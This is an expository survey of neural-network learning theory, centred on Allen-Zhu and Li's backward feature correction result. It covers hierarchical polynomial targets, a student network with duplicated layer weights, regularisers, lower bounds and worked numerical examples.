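Bad local minima are one reason why the middle is hard. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds a hierarchy of them, at distinct loss levels, when student and teacher have equal width, and notes that extra neurons do not remove them all. Weight decay alone does not solve the problem on finite training sets either. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, 2025) proves that bad minima become a negligible fraction of all local minima only when the width is at least of order $\min(n^d,2^n)$ for $n$ examples in dimension $d$. For $n=100$ and large $d$, this is about $10^{30}$ neurons. Even at that width, training from small initial weights can end at a bad minimum.

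In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the whole path of population gradient flow for two teacher neurons at an angle of at most 90 degrees and two student neurons with output weights fixed at 1. From a small start, both student neurons first turn towards the bisector of the teacher's neurons and approach a saddle point. If the teacher neurons are perpendicular, the student neurons have a combined length of 1.51 at this saddle, and the squared loss is about 0.18, down from 1.32 at zero weights. The student neurons then separate and typically converge to the two teacher neurons. Every stationary point with both student neurons nonzero is either a perfect solution or a saddle. The linear part of the labels causes both student neurons to turn towards the bisector at first, and Zhou and Ge's preprocessing removes that part.

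Tinaz and colleagues train both layers together on a fixed training set, without preprocessing or weight decay. With a number of examples proportional to $d$, gradient descent from small random weights avoids the cancelling solutions and converges exponentially fast. The result covers only linear targets and requires the two output weights to start with opposite signs. In their experiments, runs got stuck only when the signs were equal, which happens half the time.

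*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, whose lead author is also Zhou, comes closest to removing the middle stage. It trains a network of polynomial width from a standard random start, without layerwise stages, on slightly more than $d^3$ examples. The network first learns the right total size for its neurons, then the teacher's subspace, and finally the individual directions. Because the total size stays nearly constant after the first phase, useful neurons can grow only as others shrink.

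Weight decay speeds up this exchange, as a simplified model in the paper shows. Let $p$ be the size of the useful neurons and $q$ that of their competitors, with

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\bigl(-\lambda+A(1-p-q)+\kappa(1-p)\bigr),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=q\bigl(-\lambda+A(1-p-q)\bigr).$$

The advantage of the useful neurons is $\kappa(1-p)$. Without weight decay, $p$ approaches 1, so the advantage disappears and $q$ falls only like $1/t$. Weight decay keeps $p$ slightly below 1, so the advantage persists and $q$ falls exponentially. For $A=10$, $\kappa=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, $q$ falls to $10^{-6}$ in about 1,000 time units, compared with about 1.1 million when $\lambda=0$. The algorithm keeps $\lambda$ constant until the neurons have nearly the right sizes, then sets it to zero. The last step of the proof uses the local convergence theorem of Zhou, Ge and Jin.

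This result still relies on a modified gradient flow during one short interval, although unmodified gradient descent behaved in the same way in an experiment. It also assumes an even activation, orthonormal teacher neurons with equal output weights, and student output weights tied to positive values, so a pair like $(a,w)$ and $(-a,w)$ cannot occur. For teachers with output weights of both signs and neurons at general angles, nobody has yet proved that training both layers together gets through the middle stage.

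## Backward feature correction: the target functions, the network and the penalties

Most of the guarantees so far are for networks in which a single hidden layer learns features. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove that a variant of SGD can train a network with a slowly growing number of such layers. The targets are high-degree polynomials, which the network learns as a chain of quadratic functions. To make the proof possible, they designed a special class of targets, gave each layer of the network two sets of trainable weights, and added three penalties that practitioners do not use.

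### Targets built from layers of squares

The target is a teacher network with the activation $\sigma(z)=z^2$. Layer 0 is the input $x$, and layer 1 holds the squares of its coordinates minus their averages. Each later layer takes linear combinations of earlier layers and squares the results:

$$G^*_\ell(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J_\ell}W^*_{\ell,j}\,G^*_j(x)\Bigr),\qquad G^*(x)=\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\alpha_\ell\sum_i G^*_{\ell,i}(x).$$

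From here on, $L$ is the depth, not the loss. The set $J_\ell$ lists the layers that feed into layer $\ell$, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight of layer $\ell$ in the output, with $\alpha_2=1$. Each squaring doubles the degree, so layer $\ell$ is a polynomial of degree $2^\ell$.

A small example with standard Gaussian inputs and $L=3$ is

$$G^*(x)=(x_1^2-1)^2+(x_2^2-1)^2+\alpha_3\Bigl[\bigl((x_1^2-1)^2+x_3\bigr)^2+\bigl((x_2^2-1)^2+x_4\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

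It has two trainable layers, because layers 0 and 1 are fixed. A general polynomial of degree eight in $d$ variables has on the order of $d^8$ coefficients, but here a learner that already knows the second layer only has to find a quadratic function of that layer and the input.

The class comes with four restrictions on the teacher.

- **Connections.** From layer 3 on, each layer takes input from the layer just before it and from at least one layer three or more steps back (a skip connection), but not from the layer two steps back. With a connection two steps back, the same monomial could arise in several ways, and the proof could not tell which weights produced it. An ordinary chain of layers has no skip connections, so the theorem does not cover it.
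- **Widths.** The number of neurons $k_\ell$ shrinks quickly with depth. The informal description gives $k_\ell\approx d^{1/2^\ell}$, or about 32, 6 and 2 neurons in layers 2 to 4 when $d=10^6$.
- **Conditioning.** All singular values of the weight matrices lie between $1/\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so no layer comes close to erasing a feature that it receives.
- **Information gap.** Each deeper layer contributes much less to the output than the one before it, so $\alpha_{\ell+1}$ is much smaller than $\alpha_\ell$.

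The inputs can be standard Gaussian or come from certain mixtures of Gaussians. The proof mainly needs the distribution to be degree-preserving, meaning that a polynomial with a small average square also has small coefficients in its highest degree. A small population loss then implies that the student's coefficients are close to the teacher's. A finite training set of polynomial size cannot have this property when the degree grows, so the main argument is about the population loss, as in most of the earlier proofs.

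### How large the gap has to be

To interpret the information gap in classification, suppose the label is the sign of $x_0+G^*(x)$, where $x_0$ is an extra Gaussian input and $G^*$ has variance one. Adding layer $\ell$ then changes the label on roughly a fraction $\alpha_\ell$ of inputs, so a gap means that examples which need a deeper network are rarer. Allen-Zhu and Li consider this typical of image classification and support it with experiments.

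In the theorem's main special case, the condition is

$$\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}}{\alpha_\ell}\le d^{-1/C^\ell},\qquad k_\ell\le d^{1/C^{\ell+C_1}},$$

for integer constants $C>C_1\ge2$. The condition on $\alpha$ looks mild. With $C=3$ and $d=10^6$, the third layer can have $\alpha_3=0.22$ and the fourth $\alpha_4=0.13$. The width condition is far stricter than the informal description suggests. Even with the smallest constants, $C=3$ and $C_1=2$, layer 2 can have two neurons only if $d\ge2^{81}$, which is about $2\times10^{24}$.

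The general version of the theorem has no fixed limit on width, but it needs a larger gap for wider or less well-conditioned teachers. The required ratio $\alpha_\ell/\alpha_{\ell+1}$ also contains the factor

$$\Bigl(\log\frac d\varepsilon\Bigr)^{c_0 2^\ell},\qquad c_0\ge2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. For $d=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\ell=2$, this factor is at least $5\times10^7$, so $\alpha_3$ can be at most $2\times10^{-8}$. At that size a student could ignore the third layer and still reach the target error. If all other factors equal 1, the third layer starts to matter only for errors below about $10^{-12}$. The theorem is therefore about how costs grow as $d$ goes to infinity, and its conditions are not realistic for networks of ordinary size.

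### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Suppose the depth $L$ is of smaller order than $\log\log d$. For every target in the special case and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm finds a student $F$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\,(G^*(x)-F(x))^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

with probability at least 0.99. The number of examples, the width of the student and the running time are all polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$. The general theorem gives a more explicit sample count, in which the main terms are $d^2$ and $d/\varepsilon^6$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ these are $10^4$ and $10^8$, before a further factor that depends on the depth, widths and conditioning. SGD draws its examples from one fixed training set and can reuse them, so the guarantee is for finite data even though much of the proof is about the population loss.

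The depth may grow with $d$, but extremely slowly. $\log_2\log_2 d$ reaches 10 only when $d$ is $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$. Allen-Zhu and Li need this limit because a polynomial of degree $2^L$ can otherwise take values too large for a polynomial-time algorithm. They also need the depth to grow, because a fixed depth fixes the degree, and a kernel method can learn polynomials of fixed degree in polynomial time.

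If the gaps are no larger than the theorem requires, $\alpha_L$ is at least $1/\sqrt d$, so a student cannot reach an error of $1/d^4$ without learning every layer, including the deepest.

Two extensions cover less idealised labels. If the labels are only close to some teacher in the class, with mean squared difference $\mathrm{OPT}$, the algorithm reaches squared error $(1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon^2$ for any constant $\gamma>0$. For the two-class labels described above, a version that uses the logistic loss misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, provided $\varepsilon$ is not extremely small.

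### What the lower bounds rule out

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that several kinds of non-hierarchical learner need $d^{\Omega(2^L)}$ examples, features or neurons, which is more than any polynomial in $d$ as $L$ grows.

The lower bound for kernel methods uses teachers with one neuron per layer and weights spread equally over a random set of $2^{L-1}$ coordinates. Each Gaussian input is its absolute value times a random sign, so the top layer contains the product of the signs of the chosen coordinates, which is a parity. A kernel predictor trained on $N$ examples is a combination of $N$ fixed functions, so it can fit only about $N$ of these uncorrelated parities. With fewer than $\frac1{1000}\binom{d}{2^{L-1}}$ examples, every kernel method fails on at least 99% of these teachers. For $d=1000$ and $L=4$, this threshold is about $2\times10^{16}$. The bound does not apply to a hierarchical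 learner, because it can find the chosen coordinates from the second layer, where the same weights appear in a polynomial of degree four.

The same argument applies to linear regression over any fixed set of features, including those of the neural tangent kernel, but it bounds the number of features instead of the number of examples. A separate proof shows that a two-layer network with polynomial activations of suitably high degree cannot represent the target accurately if it has too few neurons, however it is trained. This proof does not cover the ReLU.

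These bounds are also asymptotic. The kernel theorem formally requires $L\le(\log\log d)/100$, so for $L=3$ the dimension $d$ would have more than $10^{89}$ digits.

The stronger-sounding statement that no other efficient algorithm is known for these targets is not a theorem. The one-page version that Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) published at the Conference on Learning Theory lists kernel methods, including neural tangent kernels, under the proved lower bounds. It separately lists layerwise training, repeated use of kernel methods and training a two-layer network among simpler algorithms that the two authors do not know to work.

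Allen-Zhu and Li give informal reasons why repeated kernel methods should fail. A fixed number of rounds would still leave a polynomial of growing degree to learn, in a number of variables that is a power of $d$. A growing number of rounds would resemble layerwise training, where errors in the early features stay in place and spread to later layers. Going back to repair those features might not help either, since a small prediction error does not guarantee accurate features. These arguments are plausible, but they do not rule out a cleverer algorithm. They also do not extend to every hierarchical problem, since Ren and colleagues later proved that layerwise training is enough for their grammar-based data, where the labels give each intermediate layer a clear signal.

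### A student with two copies of each layer

The student has the same connections as the teacher, but each layer has two sets of trainable weights. The large matrices $W_\ell$ produce the layer's contribution to the output, and the small matrices $K_\ell$ produce the features that later layers use. For $j\ge2$, let $\phi_j(x)=\sigma(R_jS_j(x))$, where $R_j$ is a fixed random matrix. For $j=0$ and $j=1$, let $\phi_j$ be the input and its centred squares. Then

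$$S_\ell(x)=\sum_{j\in J_\ell}K_{\ell,j}\,\phi_j(x),\qquad F_\ell(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J_\ell}W_{\ell,j}\,\phi_j(x)\Bigr),\qquad F(x)=\sum_{\ell=2}^L\alpha_\ell\sum_iF_{\ell,i}(x).$$

The vector $S_\ell$ has $k_\ell$ entries, the same number as the teacher's layer, while $F_\ell$ has $m$ entries, a number polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$.

The student uses a random matrix $R$ to form $k(k+1)/2$ combinations of its $k$ features before squaring, because training can recover the teacher's features only up to a rotation. Suppose the teacher has two features $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the student has found $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. Both pairs have the same sum of squares, so they give the same output at this layer. But the teacher's next layer may use $s_1^2$ alone, and no linear combination of the student's two squares equals $s_1^2$. With $R$, the student has three squares, and their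 linear combinations include $s_1^2$, $s_2^2$ and $s_1s_2$ with probability one. Later layers can then build any quadratic function of the features, whichever rotation the student has found.

If $\phi$ collects the inputs to a layer with the large weight matrix $W_\ell$, the sum of the layer's outputs is $\|W_\ell\phi\|^2=\phi^\top W_\ell^\top W_\ell\,\phi$, which depends on $W_\ell$ only through the product $W_\ell^\top W_\ell$. The proof can show that training can always reduce the loss when $W_\ell$ has many rows, but it could not rule out training getting stuck if $W_\ell$ had as few rows as the teacher.

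**The small weights $K$.** The extra rows of $W$ make its features inaccurate. For example, if the teacher's weight matrix is the single row $(1,0)$ and $W$ has the rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.01)$, then $W^\top W$ differs from the teacher's product by only $0.0001$, but $W$ has a spurious second feature of size $0.01$. In general, an error $\epsilon$ in the product allows an error of $\sqrt\epsilon$ in the features. The one-row matrix $K$ that best matches $W^\top W$ is $(1,0)$, which leaves out the spurious feature. Passing the features of $K$ to later layers keeps the error at order $\epsilon$. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to knowledge distillation, in which a small network is trained to imitate a large one.

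**Truncated activations.** During training, the activations inside $\phi_j$ equal $z^2$ up to a large limit $B'$ and are constant beyond $2B'$. One reason for truncating is that averages of high-degree polynomials are hard to estimate from samples. For $L=3$ the squared error has degree 16. The average of $z^{16}$ for a standard Gaussian $z$ is about two million, and estimating it to within 10% takes almost five million examples, because rare large values dominate the average. Without truncation, making the training loss close to the population loss for all weights at once would take at least on the order of $d^{2^L}$ examples. Truncation also keeps the gradients from changing too quickly. The final guarantee holds even for the untruncated network, because Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the features rarely reach the limit during training. They point out that practitioners keep activations bounded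 by other means, such as batch normalisation.

### The four terms of the regulariser

Training minimises the squared error of the truncated network plus a regulariser. For one layer, let $K_p$ and $W_p$ be the blocks of weights that act on the previous layer, and $K_s$ and $W_s$ the blocks that act on the skip connections. Dropping the layer index, the layer's regulariser is

$$\lambda_3\|K_p^\top K_s-W_p^\top W_s\|_F^2+\lambda_4\|K_p^\top K_p-W_p^\top W_p\|_F^2+\lambda_5\|K^\top K-W^\top W\|_F^2+\lambda_6\bigl(\|K\|_F^2+\|W\|_F^2\bigr).$$

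The first three terms push $K^\top K$ towards $W^\top W$ and are zero when the two are equal. The last term is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the weights bounded.

An example with a single feature of each kind shows why there are three imitation terms. Let $u$ be a feature from the previous layer and $v$ one from a skip connection, and let the teacher's layer compute $(u+v)^2$. The student's layer computes

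$$\|W_pu+W_sv\|^2=\|W_p\|^2u^2+2\,(W_p\cdot W_s)\,uv+\|W_s\|^2v^2.$$

Both $u^2$ and $uv$ have a higher degree than any lower layer can produce, so a student that matches the labels must have $\|W_p\|^2=1$ and $W_p\cdot W_s=1$. Lower layers can also produce $v^2$, so the labels do little to constrain $\|W_s\|^2$.

The $\lambda_3$ term requires $K_pK_s=W_p\cdot W_s=1$. This still allows $K_p=2$ and $K_s=\frac12$, which would give later layers the wrong mixture of $u$ and $v$. The $\lambda_4$ term rules this out by requiring $K_p^2=1$, so $K_p=K_s=1$ up to a common sign. The $\lambda_5$ term compares all blocks, including $W_s\cdot W_s$ with $K_s^2$. If $W_p=(1,0)$ and $W_s=(1,5)$, both products that the labels determine are correct, but the layer's output contains an unwanted $25v^2$. At $K_p=K_s=1$, the $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$ terms are zero, while the $\lambda_5$ term is $(1-26)^2\lambda_5=625\lambda_5$.

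With several features per layer, the labels no longer determine $W_p^\top W_p$ completely. The monomial $s_1s_2s_3s_4$ can come from $(s_1s_2)(s_3s_4)$ or from $(s_1s_3)(s_2s_4)$, and weight can shift between the two without changing the output. The products of previous-layer and skip features do not have this ambiguity. The proof uses them to determine $K$ up to an unknown invertible matrix, then uses the remaining information about $W_p^\top W_p$ to show that this matrix is close to a rotation. Every layer from the third on must therefore have a skip connection.

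Allen-Zhu and Li describe their regularisers as common in practice and as squared norms of weight matrices. This is accurate for weight decay, but the other terms penalise differences between products of weights in a duplicated layer, so they are non-standard regularisation in the sense used here.

### Algorithm 1

Training starts with all of $W$ and $K$ at zero and the matrices $R$ random. The algorithm unlocks the layers one at a time, as the objective falls below preset thresholds, and each SGD step updates only the unlocked weights. In the special case of the theorem, it unlocks $W_\ell$ at the threshold $\alpha_{\ell-1}^2/d^{1/(3C^{\ell-1})}$ and $K_\ell$ at $\alpha_\ell^2/d^{1/(6C^\ell)}$. The table gives the values for $L=3$, $C=3$, $d=10^6$ and the largest allowed $\alpha_3$.

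| Value of the objective | What the algorithm adds |
|---|---|
| Start | Large weights $W_2$ |
| 0.77 | Small weights $K_2$ and their imitation penalties |
| 0.60 | Large weights $W_3$ |
| 0.043 | Small weights $K_3$ and their imitation penalties |

Once unlocked, a layer keeps training, unlike in layerwise training. $W_2$ and $K_2$ therefore continue to train while the third layer learns, which is essential for backward feature correction. The stages are used to simplify the analysis. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, even if all layers can train from the start, the higher ones in practice learn little of the complex part of the target until the lower ones are good enough.

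**The warm start.** When the algorithm unlocks $K_\ell$, it computes a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the product $W_s^\top W_p$. The number of singular values above $1/(10\kappa^2)$ gives the teacher's width $k_\ell$, which the algorithm does not know in advance. Keeping only these values, $U\Sigma V$, it sets

$$K_s^\top=U\Sigma^{1/2},\qquad K_p=\Sigma^{1/2}V.$$

This makes the $\lambda_3$ term almost zero, but the $\lambda_4$ and $\lambda_5$ terms can still be large. The algorithm gives these two terms smaller coefficients so that adding them does not undo the progress. The warm start happens once per layer and also keeps $K_\ell$ from getting close to singular, which would complicate the proof. Allen-Zhu and Li say that it contributes little to learning the target, because the objective is still around $\alpha_\ell^2$ afterwards and SGD has to reduce it further.

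Each update of $W$ includes very small Gaussian noise. The proof shows that, while layer $\ell$ is the deepest unlocked layer and the objective is above about $4\alpha_{\ell+1}^2$, either the gradient is large enough to make progress or the objective curves downwards in some direction. In the second case, the noise moves the weights off the saddle point. The first such point is the start, since the gradient of $\|W\phi\|^2$ is zero at $W=0$. Unlike the much stronger noise in mean-field Langevin dynamics, this noise does not act as a penalty that spreads neurons out.

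The algorithm keeps a target error $\varepsilon_0$. When the objective falls below $\varepsilon_0^2/4$, it halves $\varepsilon_0$ and divides the weight decay coefficient by four. As in Zhou and Ge's proof, a fixed coefficient would leave a permanent error.

**Unknown scales.** The student's output uses the teacher's scales $\alpha_\ell$ and connections $J_\ell$, which a learner would not normally know. Allen-Zhu and Li propose trying all plausible values. Each $\alpha_\ell$ has to be right only up to a constant factor, so about $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^L$ combinations are enough, and there are at most $2^{O(L^2)}$ sets of connections. Both numbers are small compared with a polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ because $L$ is tiny, but each combination needs its own training run. They say the algorithm could learn these quantities during training, but this would make the procedure more complicated.

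### Whether the penalties do the correcting

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that SGD corrects the lower layers without help from the penalties. Each penalty contains the weights of only one layer, so it cannot pass information from a higher layer to a lower one. The squared error is the only part of the objective that connects the layers.

The proof relies on the imitation penalties to complete the corrections. A layer's own contribution to the output depends on $W_\ell$, while the features it passes on depend on $K_\ell$. When a better fit to the labels improves $W_\ell$, the penalties ensure that $K_\ell$ improves too. If the whole objective is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the mismatch in a penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ has squared size at most $\varepsilon^2/\lambda$. The coefficients are slightly below $\alpha_\ell^2$, so the bound on the mismatch is slightly above $\varepsilon/\alpha_\ell$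 and shrinks as the objective falls. A standard network has only one set of weights per layer, so it does not need this step, but the theorem does not show that its features would become equally accurate.

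## Backward feature correction: how later layers repair earlier ones

When a lower layer trains alone, gradient descent fits it to the whole label, including the part that only deeper layers can produce, so its features come out slightly wrong. They improve once the deeper layers also train and fit that part of the label. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this happens for their hierarchical targets.

### An example with two trainable layers

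The target is

$$G^*(x)=x_1^4+x_2^4+\alpha\bigl[(x_1^4+x_3)^2+(x_2^4+x_4)^2\bigr],\qquad \alpha=0.1.$$

Layers 0 and 1 hold the inputs and their squares, so only layers 2 and 3 are trainable. Layer 2 squares linear combinations of the $x_i^2$, so it can produce $x_1^4+x_2^4$. Layer 3 squares linear combinations of layer 2's outputs and the inputs, so it can produce the rest.

Suppose layer 2 trains alone at first. It can only produce polynomials of degree four, but the bracket contains terms of degree five and eight, such as $2\alpha x_1^4x_3$. Training reduces the loss by approximating these terms with terms of degree four. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, for some input distributions the best fit replaces $x_1^4$ with $(x_1^2+\alpha x_3^2)^2$ and $x_2^4$ with $(x_2^2+\alpha x_4^2)^2$.

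Expanding the first square gives $x_1^4+2\alpha x_1^2x_3^2+\alpha^2x_3^4$, so layer 2 is wrong by an amount of order $\alpha=0.1$. Allen-Zhu and Li call this over-fitting, but more data would not remove the error, because even with the exact population loss the layer would fit a real part of the label with the wrong terms.

Layer 3 now starts to train. Instead of $x_1^4$ it receives the flawed feature $h=(x_1^2+\alpha x_3^2)^2$, from which it can build $\alpha(h+x_3)^2$. The error in this term is

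$$\alpha(h+x_3)^2-\alpha(x_1^4+x_3)^2=\alpha\,(h-x_1^4)\,(h+x_1^4+2x_3).$$

The factor $h-x_1^4$ is layer 2's error, which is already of order $\alpha$. Layer 3 therefore fits its part of the target to order $\alpha^2=0.01$, although its inputs are wrong by 0.1.

Both layers contribute to the output, so layer 2 now only has to fit what remains of the label after subtracting layer 3's contribution. The high-degree part of that remainder has shrunk from order 0.1 to order 0.01. In layer 2's best fit, the unwanted terms $\alpha x_3^2$ and $\alpha x_4^2$ shrink to something like $\alpha^2x_3^2$ and $\alpha^2x_4^2$, so the layer's error falls to order 0.01. With better features, layer 3 can fit its part with error of order 0.001, and the process continues until the error is as small as desired.

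In forward feature learning, layer 3 learns its features as simple functions of layer 2's features. In backward feature correction, layer 2's features improve because layer 3 now fits more of the label. When gradient descent trains both layers, the two processes happen at the same time rather than alternating.

The correction reaches layer 2 mainly through the error in the output. If $r=G^*-F$ is the remaining error of the student $F=F_2+\alpha F_3$, the gradient of the squared loss for layer 2 is

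$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r\,(\nabla F_2+\alpha\nabla F_3)\bigr].$$

The term that passes through layer 3 carries an extra factor $\alpha$. Most of the improvement comes from the change in $r$, which no longer includes layer 3's contribution. Allen-Zhu and Li relate this to experiments on ResNets in which researchers blocked the gradient through the hidden weights, leaving only the gradient through the identity connections, and reached comparable accuracy. In the proof's student network, the two terms act on separate copies of layer 2's weights, $W_2$ and $K_2$, and the imitation penalties pass the improvement from $W_2$ to $K_2$.

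### How small alpha has to be

The argument so far counts powers of $\alpha$ and ignores constants. A version with a single feature $h$ shows how much the constants matter. Let the target be $h+\alpha h^2$, and let the student's layers contribute $ch$ and $\alpha(ch)^2$, so the correct value is $c=1$. Now alternate between the layers. Hold layer 3 at its current value, and refit layer 2 to the rest of the label by least squares. Each refit gives

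$$c_{\text{new}}=1+\alpha m\,(1-c^2),\qquad m=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h^3]}{\mathbb{E}[h^2]}.$$

If $h$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $m=3/4$. For $\alpha=0.1$, layer 2 alone learns $c=1.075$, and the next three refits give 0.988, 1.0017 and 0.9997. Near the solution, each refit multiplies the error by about $-2\alpha m=-0.15$.

If instead $h=x^4$ for a standard Gaussian $x$, then $m=99$, because rare large inputs dominate the averages. The error then shrinks only if $\alpha$ is below $1/198$, or about 0.005. So a contribution of $\alpha=0.1$ is small enough only when the features have moderate size. This is one reason the theorem, which covers Gaussian inputs and much higher degrees, needs such large gaps between layers.

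### What forward feature learning achieves alone

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, had already proved a result that uses only forward feature learning. Its targets have the form

$$H(x)=F(x)+\alpha\,G(F(x)),$$

where $F$ is a simple base signal with several outputs and $\alpha\,G(F)$ is a smaller, more complicated signal built from it. The student is a residual network with two hidden layers whose outputs are added together, and plain SGD trains both layers at once. For any input distribution, the squared error falls to order $\alpha^4$, ignoring factors that depend on the complexity of $G$. A student that learned only $F$ would have a squared error of order $\alpha^2$. For $\alpha=0.1$ these are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the network does learn most of the complicated signal.

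The number of examples depends on how complicated $F$ and $G$ are separately, not on how complicated their composition is. If $F$ is linear and $G$ is a polynomial of fixed degree $k$, about $d/\alpha^8$ examples are enough. Kernel methods need on the order of $d^k$ examples for a hard family of such targets.

The error stops at $\alpha^4$ because the lower layer never improves. It approximates $F$ only to within order $\alpha$, and the upper layer applies $\alpha\,G$ to this approximation, which leaves an output error of order $\alpha^2$. The proof does not rule out that the lower layer has learned $F+\alpha R$ and the upper layer $G(F)-R$, for an arbitrary bounded function $R$. These two errors cancel in the output, so the loss can be small despite them. In their later paper, Allen-Zhu and Li point out that two rounds of a kernel method give the same guarantee. The first round fits an approximation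 of $F$, and the second uses that approximation as extra input.

Even this result requires the two layers to train together. A frozen lower layer would keep its error of order $\alpha$, and the upper layer would have to remove that error using only the flawed features as input. Allen-Zhu and Li considered that correction very hard and perhaps impossible.

With more layers, an uncorrected error hides the later parts of the target. Suppose layers 2, 3 and 4 contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01 to the output. If layer 2's features stay wrong by 0.1, layer 3's contribution stays wrong by about 0.01, which is as large as layer 4's entire contribution. Training then cannot separate layer 4's part of the target from the errors in the layers below. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore regard backward correction as critical for going beyond three layers.

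### The right function in the wrong basis

In the 2019 setting the labels reveal the base signal almost directly, since each label is the vector $F(x)$ plus a small term. In the later theorem each label is a single number, so the features are hidden. This creates a difficulty that backward correction does not solve. In the toy example, layer 2 might fit $x_1^4+x_2^4$ perfectly and still learn the wrong features, because

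$$\tfrac15(x_1^2+2x_2^2)^2+\tfrac15(2x_1^2-x_2^2)^2=x_1^4+x_2^4.$$

Layer 3 needs $x_1^4$ on its own to build $(x_1^4+x_3)^2$. It could not separate $x_1^4$ from $x_2^4$ using the two squares above, because their only combinations without an $x_1^2x_2^2$ term are multiples of $x_1^4+x_2^4$.

A third neuron removes the difficulty. For example, adding $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$ gives

$$x_1^4=-\tfrac15(x_1^2+2x_2^2)^2+\tfrac2{15}(2x_1^2-x_2^2)^2+\tfrac23(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2.$$

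The coefficients don't have to be chosen carefully. If the neurons are $(a_ix_1^2+b_ix_2^2)^2$ with independent standard Gaussian $a_i$ and $b_i$, the average of many neurons is close to $x_1^4+x_2^4$, so the layer still fits its part of the label. Linear combinations of any three neurons almost surely give each of $x_1^4$, $x_2^4$ and $x_1^2x_2^2$ separately.

In the student network, the fixed random matrices $R_\ell$ supply this variety. The combination needed to recover a feature may have large coefficients, which would magnify errors. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, with probability 0.99, the magnification is at most polynomial in the width and depth. The extra neurons here give the next layer a richer set of features, whereas in learning proofs they usually serve to make a layer easier to train.

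### Theorem 2

The theorem compares the features $S_{\ell'}$ that the student passes on from layer $\ell'$ with the teacher's features $S^*_{\ell'}$. Suppose that at some point in training the first $\ell$ layers of the student predict the labels with squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$. Then for every layer $\ell'\le\ell$ there is a rotation $U_{\ell'}$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|S^*_{\ell'}(x)-U_{\ell'}S_{\ell'}(x)\bigr\|^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2+\varepsilon^2}{\alpha_{\ell'}^2}.$$

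The rotation accounts for the choice of basis. In the numerator, $\alpha_{\ell+1}$ is the size of the part of the target that the first $\ell$ layers cannot produce. Training a deeper layer replaces $\alpha_{\ell+1}$ with the smaller $\alpha_{\ell+2}$ and makes a smaller $\varepsilon$ possible, so the bound falls for all the layers below. For the deepest layer $L$, $\alpha_{L+1}=0$.

The table gives the square root of the bound, ignoring constants, for a network whose deepest layer is layer 4, with $\alpha_2=1$, $\alpha_3=0.1$ and $\alpha_4=0.01$. We assume that each stage of training before the last reduces the output error to the size of the missing layers, and that the last stage reduces it to 0.001.

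| Layers in training | Output error | Error in layer 2's features | Error in layer 3's features | Error in layer 4's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| 2 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Each new layer improves every layer below it by a factor of ten. The corrections are small compared with the features because the lower layers alone fit most of the label. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore describe backward feature correction as a local correction.

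The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out enormous factors that depend on the depth, the widths and the conditioning of the teacher. In the detailed version of the theorem, the factor on the squared error for layer 2 exceeds $10^{163}$, even with every quantity describing the teacher and the inputs set to 1. The table therefore shows how the bound scales but does not predict the errors of a real network.

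### How the forward and backward steps alternate

The proof is an induction in which a more accurate output implies more accurate features, which in turn make a still more accurate output possible. Suppose that the output error is $\varepsilon$ and that each layer $\ell'\le\ell$ has features with error $\varepsilon/\alpha_{\ell'}$. Layer $\ell+1$ builds on features with error $\varepsilon/\alpha_\ell$, and its contribution carries the weight $\alpha_{\ell+1}$. The student can therefore match that contribution to within about

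$$\alpha_{\ell+1}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha_\ell}=\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}}{\alpha_\ell}\,\varepsilon.$$

The information gap makes this smaller than $\varepsilon$, so training can reduce the output error to some $\hat\varepsilon$ between the two values.

- **Forward:** layer $\ell+1$ has learned its features with error about $\hat\varepsilon/\alpha_{\ell+1}$.
- **Backward:** after subtracting layer $\ell+1$'s contribution, the lower layers fit their own part of the target to within order $\hat\varepsilon$, so their feature errors fall to $\hat\varepsilon/\alpha_{\ell'}$.

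The argument then repeats with $\hat\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. If the ratio $\alpha_{\ell+1}/\alpha_\ell$ is 0.1, each repetition can lower the error by up to a factor of 10, so lowering it from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ takes at least four repetitions.

The formal proof is by induction on the number of layers. It first treats the top layer as an error of size $\alpha_L$, which gives rough accuracy for the layers below. These rough features suffice to identify the top layer's weights, and knowing those weights then makes the estimates for the lower layers more accurate.

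### Comparing coefficients

Both steps assume that layer $\ell+1$ has learned its own part of the target, but a small output error does not guarantee this. Layer $\ell+1$ can produce polynomials up to degree $2^{\ell+1}$, including terms that belong to the layers below. In the toy example, the contributions of layers 2 and 3 could be wrong by $+\alpha Q$ and $-\alpha Q$, for some degree-four polynomial $Q$, and the output would still be right.

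The proof therefore begins with monomials of degree above $2^\ell$, which no lower layer can produce. In $(x_1^4+x_3)^2=x_1^8+2x_1^4x_3+x_3^2$, these are the terms of degrees eight and five.

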